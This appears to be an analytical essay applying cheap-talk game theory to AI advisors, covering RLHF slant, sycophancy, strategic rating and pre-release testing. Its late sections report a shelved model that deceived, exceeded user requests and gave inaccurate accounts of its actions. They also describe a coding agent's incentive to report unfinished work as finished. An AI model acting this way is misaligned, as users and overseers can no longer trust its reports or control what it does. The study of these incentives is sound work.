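The instability result applies to biases above 0.1 on a six-state grid. For most of these biases, Condorelli and Furlan's learners nonetheless settled near an equilibrium. The two studies treat spare messages differently, which probably explains the disagreement.

Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation die out. Once the sender stops using a message, the receiver stops learning about it and keeps its last response. If that response doesn't appeal to the sender in any state, nothing disturbs the equilibrium. They report that when the sender had more messages than it needed, the receiver learned responses to the spare ones that gave the sender no reason to use them. In the other model, the sender never stops experimenting and the receiver always works out the correct response, so a spare message always leads to 0.5.

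The receivers in the two studies also learn at different speeds. Calvano and colleagues extend their theorem to a receiver that learns gradually, but only if its learning becomes ever faster relative to the sender's. Condorelli and Furlan's two players learn at the same rate, so the extension doesn't cover them. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

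The studies also differ on whether slower cooling helps. It helped Condorelli and Furlan's learners. In Calvano and colleagues' study, it helped the sender when the sender had no bias, but lowered the sender's final payoff when there was a bias. A developer who is unsure whether the advisor's interests match the user's can't know in advance which schedule is better.

Users may also adjust more slowly than the advisor. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that advice would then become less informative. The advisor would be responding to habits users were already changing, and its messages might become more extreme or collapse into babbling. In the three-message example, a short delay does little harm. If the receiver interprets each round's messages by the previous round's meanings, its average loss rises from 0.0218 to 0.0238, still below the equilibrium loss.

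A receiver that changes its responses only slightly each round might stop the cycle. Suppose A is spare and the receiver responds to B with 0.15. The response to A would drift up towards 0.5, but once it passed 0.05, the sender would start to use A in the lowest states, where its ideal action is about 0.1, and the response would fall again. Communication would stay close to the two-message equilibrium, with a loss of about 0.031. This supports the conjecture that a slow receiver learns less, but in this example the advice would remain far more useful than babbling.

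### Earlier work on how languages evolve

The process in the table is almost the same as the best-response dynamics of Gordon and colleagues, but theirs settle at the most informative equilibrium from any starting point. The two differ again in how the receiver interprets an unused message. Gordon and colleagues assume that both players respect an agreed order of messages, even for messages the sender never uses. Under this assumption, A is still the lowest message after it drops out of use in round 6, so the receiver would take it to mean state 0 and respond with 0. A sender in state 0 wants a response of 0.1, so it prefers the response to B, which is about 0.16, to a response of 0. Message A therefore stays unused, and B and C settle into the two-message equilibrium.

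*Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games* also finds that every run of its algorithm converges. The algorithm starts by giving each of finitely many states its own message. If the sender can gain by misreporting, it switches to a better message in one randomly chosen state, and the receiver best-responds before the next change.

Evolutionary models replace the two players with populations in which successful strategies spread. Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary stability in games of communication*, prove that stable outcomes are efficient when the players' interests coincide. When interests coincide only partly, no set of outcomes that includes babbling meets their stability condition. Schlag (1994), in *When Does Evolution Lead to Efficiency in Communication Games?*, found that when senders and receivers form separate populations with no common interest, no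 set of outcomes meets even minimal requirements for stability. Conflicting interests can therefore prevent a language from settling, much as in the cycling result.

People's languages can shift too. In *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues had people play laboratory games with imperfectly aligned incentives. Some participants started with messages that already had meanings. Those meanings often deteriorated or changed during play, though the participants still managed to communicate.

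There is less evidence on larger learning systems. Condorelli and Furlan describe a 2021 study by Noukhovitch and colleagues in which neural networks learned to communicate despite a bias. The states in that game lie on a circle, and nobody has worked out its equilibria, so we can't tell from the study whether the networks conveyed more or less than theory allows.

### From tables to language models

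A table for 21 states and 21 messages has 441 cells, and the simulations with a bias ran for ten million rounds, so the sender can try every message in every state many times. It can also change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others, because each state has its own cells. A language model is rarely trained on the same prompt twice, and its answers to all prompts depend on the same weights. If training taught it to exaggerate in one state, it would probably exaggerate in similar states too. The state-by-state borrowing that drives the escalator might then become a general upward shift, which users could subtract.

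A language model also starts with words that already have meanings, and the penalty in RLHF discourages it from moving far from its earlier behavior. A user who reads an unusual phrase will probably rely on its ordinary meaning instead of assuming that the model chose it at random. This resembles the agreed order in Gordon and colleagues' model, where the language settles. However, when Calvano and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from a natural vocabulary, or included some receivers who took messages literally, the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary, but the general patterns of learning were the same as before.

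The researchers acknowledge the doubts about applying such a simple learner to real systems, but defend it as a transparent benchmark and a building block of more advanced methods. They also plan experiments with people. They argue that reward pushes a sender away from useless messages when both sides want the same thing, and this part of their argument seems the most likely to carry over to real systems. The precise cycle is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how the receiver interprets messages that the sender uses only by accident.

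Both studies also reward the sender according to the receiver's action, using a formula that includes $b$, whereas ordinary RLHF scores text. The closest match to the studies' reward is training on what users eventually do or gain, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, but the simulated customers there don't learn how to interpret the assistant as it changes.

Successive releases could also set off the familiar chase in which users correct for a bias and the advisor exaggerates more to compensate. Each version's weights stay fixed until the next release, so users could adjust to it, and the developer would then train the next version on their new behaviour. With the bias constant at $b=0.04$, successive versions would overstate the state by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, as long as the scale had room. Just after each release, users' actions would be 0.04 too high, but once they adjusted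 they would learn the exact state.

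## When the bias is settled before the talk and responds to the receiver

A model's weights don't change between releases, so a user may be able to treat its bias as a constant, however complicated the training that produced it. This is the best defence of applying cheap talk theory to AI advisors. The theory also leaves out how a lobbyist came to have his interests. It requires only that the bias exist before the conversation and that nothing said in the conversation change it. A user's ratings today can affect only a later version of the model, and one user's ratings among millions will hardly affect that version.

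The defence is right that the weights are frozen before the conversation starts. But they fix a policy, which responds differently to different prompts, and the user writes part of the prompt. The sycophant described earlier, with a pull of 0.1 towards the user's opinion $u$, has a bias of $0.1(u-s)$. The weights fix this formula, but the user supplies $u$. A user who thinks every state equally likely can therefore get better advice by stating an opinion of 0.5 instead of 0.7, which cuts their expected loss from 0.0123 to 0.0055. If the pull appears only when the user states an opinion, stating none removes the bias.

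In products with memory, the user may have stated the opinion weeks ago. The product adds notes from earlier conversations to the prompt before a new conversation begins, so the bias is again settled in advance and the defence still holds. But the user may not remember the earlier remark or know that the model has a note of it, in which case the assumption that both sides know $b$ fails.

Frequent updates cause a similar problem, because learning a slant takes time. Suppose a model's answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.12. A user who checks 36 answers against the truth can estimate the slant with a standard error of 0.02. If the developer replaces the model after only nine checks, the standard error is 0.04. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release, so most users had no chance to measure its slant.

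A fixed bias is a defensible assumption within one conversation, if the user knows how the model reacts to what they tell it. Over longer periods, the bias depends on what developers and users do before the conversation starts, and economists can model those choices as an earlier stage of the game.

### Acquiring a stake before the talk

*Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest* (Antić and Persico, 2020) adds a stage before the talk in which each party acquires a stake, such as shares in a company. Everyone sees these stakes, and then the sender learns the state and talks to the receiver. The stakes determine which action each party wants, and therefore the bias.

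In one of their examples, a controlling shareholder decides how much capital $a$ to put into a venture, and an activist shareholder learns its expected return $s$. An investor who holds a share $\theta$ of the venture and has risk aversion $r$ gets

$$\theta a s-\frac{r}{2}(\theta a)^2,$$

which is highest at $a=s/(r\theta)$. Investors with larger shares bear more of the risk, so they want less capital invested. If two shareholders are equally averse to risk, they agree in every state only when their shares are equal.

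If the controlling shareholder has 30 per cent and the activist has 36 per cent, the activist wants less investment than the controlling shareholder does, and can credibly say only whether the expected return is above or below 0.75. With 40 per cent or more, the activist can't credibly say anything. With 24 per cent, it wants more investment than the controlling shareholder does and would like to exaggerate the return, but it can still convey a lot. This is because the two shareholders agree when the return is zero, and the possible cutoffs continue towards zero without end, at 0.38, 0.15, 0.06 and so on. An activist whose stake is too small can therefore convey much more here than one whose stake is too large.

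Antić and Persico prove that, under certain conditions, a competitive market in stakes leads to full alignment. An investor whose share is too large for the amount of capital invested carries too much risk and gains by selling, while one whose share is too small gains by buying. The sender and receiver also have a reason to trade with each other, because better-aligned stakes make the sender more credible. These motives disappear once everyone wants the same investment. Alignment makes full communication possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the sender and receiver could still be in a less informative equilibrium.

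They also calculate how much each side would pay for alignment in the uniform-quadratic game. In the best equilibrium, the receiver loses about $(b-b^2)/3$ and the sender about $(b+2b^2)/3$. As the bias shrinks, each further reduction is worth more to the receiver and less to the sender. At a constant price, the receiver therefore buys either full alignment or none, while the sender may remove only part of the bias. For example, if the bias is 0.2 and removing it costs 0.4 per unit, the sender would reduce it to 0.05, while the receiver would not pay to reduce it at all.

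### When the market fails to align them

Full alignment depends on the receiver being able to trade. Suppose the controlling shareholder is a founder who refuses to sell, and everyone is equally averse to risk. Full communication then requires the activist to hold as much as the founder, whose share is $\theta_R$. Antić and Persico show that this can't happen if there are more than

$$\frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{1}{\theta_R}-2\right)$$

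other investors. If the founder has 20 per cent, four others are enough to prevent it. Their demand keeps the price of shares too high for the activist to buy as many as alignment requires. They would all benefit from more credible advice, but none of them pays the activist for it.

A second problem arises when the stake must also motivate effort. For example, an owner might pay a manager in salary and shares to encourage both hard work and honest reporting. More shares motivate more effort, so the best contract gives the manager at least as many shares as alignment requires, and usually more. A manager with more shares than alignment requires is more exposed to risk than the owner, prefers a more cautious strategy, and misreports to get it. If effort matters little, the best contract might still give only enough shares for full alignment, because the gains from communication can peak sharply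 there.

A sender also has less incentive to reduce its bias when the receiver can't see the change. Suppose a shop could reduce its bias from 0.12 to 0.04 by renegotiating its commissions. If customers see the change, they believe the shop more, and its expected loss falls from 0.0496 to 0.0148. If they don't see it, they still respond to the shop's two messages with 0.13 and 0.63, and its loss falls only to 0.0336, which makes the change worth less than half as much to the shop.

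### Who chooses an AI advisor's stake

An AI model's developer sets its stake through the choice of rewards. Users can't trade with the developer over those rewards, so they are in roughly the founder's position, but unlike the founder, they also can't inspect the objective that results. If a developer pays to remove a bias, some of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, such as the readers of a report that a customer wrote with the model's help. The developer will probably spend too little on removing the bias, for the same reason that the activist buys too few shares.

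Hidden objectives can hurt the developer too, even a selfish one. Suppose a developer wants users to choose $s+0.12$ and can give its model any bias. If users could verify the bias, the developer would do best to set it to zero. Users would then learn the state exactly, and the developer would lose only $0.12^2 = 0.0144$. If users can't verify the bias, a developer whose users expected honesty would gain by secretly training the model to report $s+0.12$. Users who anticipate this treat the model as a sender with a bias of 0.12, so the developer loses 0.0496 instead of 0.0144.

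This argument assumes that users are sophisticated. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender that cares about the average response of many receivers, some of whom believe every report. In the earlier example, with a fifth of users credulous and a bias of 0.04, the exaggeration raises the average action by 0.04, which is the increase such a sender wants. A developer that judged its model by average sales would then have no reason to make the model's objective visible. Kartik and colleagues use this result to explain why regulators might have to make banks separate their research from their investment business. If every investor were sophisticated, the banks would gain by separating the two voluntarily.

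The manager's contract also has a rough parallel in training. A coding agent that earns reward when its work appears finished has a reason to finish the work, but also to report unfinished work as finished. Raising the reward to get more effort also increases the gain from a false report. The parallel is rough because Antić and Persico's manager misreports out of caution about risk.

### A slant that grows as users discount it

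Users also affect an advisor's slant by learning to correct for it. In the earlier example of successive releases, the slant grew without end because each new version added the bias to whatever users had learned to subtract. The growth stops if exaggeration is penalized.

Suppose training rewards a model most when the user's action ends up $b$ above the truth, but penalises the model for departing from the truth in its report. The model reports $s+k$ and the user subtracts an expected slant of $\hat k$, so the reward is

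$$-(k-\hat k-b)^2-c\,k^2,$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty. The best slant is

$$k=\frac{\hat k+b}{1+c}.$$

Let $b=0.1$ and $c=0.5$. Users trust the first version completely. They then learn each version's slant before the developer trains the next version on their new behaviour.

| Version | Slant users expect | Slant after training | Users' error at release | Slant if the penalty is measured from the previous version |
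|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.030 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.267 |
| Long run | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No limit |

The slant approaches $b/c$, or 0.2, at which point users subtract the right amount and learn the state. It has tripled since the first version only because users became more sceptical. A tester who mistook the slant for the bias would underestimate $b$ in the first version and overestimate it in every later one, even though the training target never changed.

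By then the exaggeration helps nobody, and the model still incurs the penalty for it. Its total loss is 0.03, compared with 0.0033 for the first version and 0.01 if it could commit to honesty and users believed it. But a developer that released an honest version without convincing users of the change would mislead them, because they would subtract 0.2 from a true report.

The KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps a model close to its starting policy, can serve as this cost. Suppose the starting model reports the truth plus normally distributed noise with variance $v$. The formula above then gives the average slant of the exact RLHF solution, with $c=\beta/(2v)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $v$ and $\beta$ are both 0.01, $c$ is 0.5.

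In the table's last column, the developer starts training each version from the one before, so the penalty discourages departures from the previous version's slanted reports instead of from the truth. Users learn each slant as before, but every version adds another 0.067. The exaggeration therefore levels off only if something outside the cycle, such as checked facts, keeps pulling the model back towards the truth.

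The process also depends on users noticing the slant and correcting for it, and the chatbot experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann didn't settle whether users do. If users never correct for it, the slant and their error both stay at 0.067.

### What happens at the top of the scale

A sender can slant a report upward by 0.2 only if the scale extends at least 0.2 above the truth. Kartik and colleagues show that with this kind of penalty and no upper limit on the scale, a strategic sender can reveal every state by exaggerating. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, proves that full revelation is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1 if, in the highest state, the truth carries the smallest penalty. The penalties Kartik considers include punishment after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures, and a dislike of lying.

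In the equilibria that Kartik focuses on, low states produce distinct, exaggerated reports. With the same values of $b$ and $c$, a report of $x$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$x-s=\frac{b}{c}\left(1-e^{-cx/b}\right).$$

The slant is zero in state 0, 0.14 in state 0.1 and 0.19 in state 0.5. A sender exaggerates to avoid being mistaken for a sender in a lower state, so a sender in state 0, the lowest state, has no reason to exaggerate.

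Claims cannot exceed 1, so the sender cannot exaggerate enough in the highest states. In state 0.9, it would need to claim about 1.1. The sender therefore claims 1 in every state above about 0.76, and the user responds with 0.88. In state 0.78, the sender could still reveal its state by claiming about 0.98, but the user would then choose 0.78. The sender's ideal is 0.88, so it prefers to claim 1 even though the penalty is a little higher.

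This shared message costs the user little. The expected loss is about 0.0012, compared with 0.0308 under cheap talk with the same bias, and 0.01 if the user simply let the advisor decide. Kartik calculates that once $c$ is at least a quarter, asking for advice is better than delegating at any bias. The threshold for silence also rises. In this class of equilibria, a completely uninformative one exists only if

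$$b\ge\tfrac14+c,$$

so with $c=0.5$ the bias must reach 0.75. As $c$ falls towards zero, the messages that reveal exact states disappear and the Crawford-Sobel intervals return.

Communication improves because the sender's payoff now depends directly on the message, so the game is no longer strictly cheap talk. In the original game, a message affects payoffs only through the action that follows, so the players could swap the meanings of "high" and "low" without changing their payoffs. Here, when the truth is 0.5, the sender loses more by claiming 0.9 than by claiming 0.6, even if the user reacts identically. This second game describes an AI advisor trained with a penalty for inaccurate statements, provided the penalty still influences what it says after training.

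The advisor might try to avoid the penalty by being vague. Kartik extends the model so that the sender can withhold information or claim only that the state lies in some range, without penalty if the range contains the truth. The earlier equilibria survive if the user treats a vague claim as a precise claim of the lowest state in the range. On a question where higher is better for the advisor, "between 0.3 and 0.9" would then have the same effect as "0.3", which the user already discounts for exaggeration. This requires a sceptical user, because one who assumed the middle of the range would reward the vagueness.

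### Users who shape the advisor on purpose

Users who know that their ratings train later versions may rate strategically. In the earlier example of pooled feedback, 55 per cent of raters wanted accurate estimates and the rest wanted estimates 0.3 too high. But answers 0.2 too high scored best, partly because they were compared with answers 0.45 too high.

Raters in the first group can change this by misreporting one preference. If they all claim to prefer the 0.45 answer to the 0.2 answer, the win rate of the 0.2 answer falls from 63 to 45 per cent, and accurate answers now score highest, at 55 per cent. Just under half of the group misreporting is enough to change the winner. The second group can retaliate by claiming to like the 0.1 answer best, which raises that answer's win rate to 82 per cent, the highest. The advisor's bias goes from 0.2 to zero to 0.1, although nobody's real preferences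 have changed.

A single rater has almost no influence on a pooled reward, so most people have little reason to plan their ratings this way. An organised campaign or a firm that instructs its annotators could have more influence. Developers who interpret those ratings as sincere would then learn the wrong objective, even with unlimited data.

Users could also penalize exaggeration itself. In the slant example, a penalty severe enough to raise $c$ from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the long-run slant from 0.2 to 0.1. But users who have learned to subtract the slant get the truth either way, so they have no reason to penalize it. Credulous users would benefit, but they don't notice the exaggeration, so they can't penalize it.

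A user whose ratings affect only their own assistant has a stronger incentive to rate flattering answers down and unwelcome corrections up, because they receive the whole benefit. Such a user resembles the receiver in Antić and Persico's model who can buy alignment. If each step of correction took the same effort, their approximation suggests that the user would either remove the bias entirely or not start. This prediction also assumes that the user wants accuracy when rating. A user who approves of flattery when they hear it would train the assistant to flatter more.

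### Developers who test between releases

Developers have much more control than users because they can measure a new version and decide not to release it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October, and researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

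*OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) also reports that, in the tests, the model could fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. In cheap talk terms, what the model did is the state, and often only the model has observed it. A false account is therefore the kind of slanted message that matters most to a user who can't check the work. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a developer can detect such behaviour and act on it before users encounter it, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. The tests may not have measured the model's objective, though, since deceptive reports could come from a trained habit.

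Testing changes how likely users should think it is that a released model has a small bias. Suppose half of all candidate versions have a bias of 0.04 and half have 0.12. If tests reject 80 per cent of the strongly biased versions and 10 per cent of the others, a released version has an 82 per cent chance of having the smaller bias. If the developer trains later candidates to pass the same tests, and the tests then reject only 30 per cent of the strongly biased versions, that chance falls to 56 per cent. Passing is therefore better evidence of a small bias when the developer hasn't trained against the test.

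A limit on slant can also interrupt the cycle of exaggeration and discounting. In the example with $b=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, a limit of 0.1 would allow the first version (slant 0.067) and block the second. Users would then have time to learn the first version's slant and correct for it. The developer would have to raise $c$ to at least 1 to keep every later version within the limit, so the limit would also give it a reason to penalise inaccuracy more heavily in training.

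Developers can also publish the objective they intend. OpenAI has done this since May 2024 with its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The document leaves much to the model's judgement, so it may be harder to tell when a model departs from that objective.

Users can read this target, but they can't see how closely training achieved it. Unless outsiders can test the released model, the developer's incentives therefore stay close to those in the hidden-stakes case, even with a published specification. If an independent tester regularly published each version's slant, users would know how much to correct for, and a developer that reduced the slant would gain their trust sooner.
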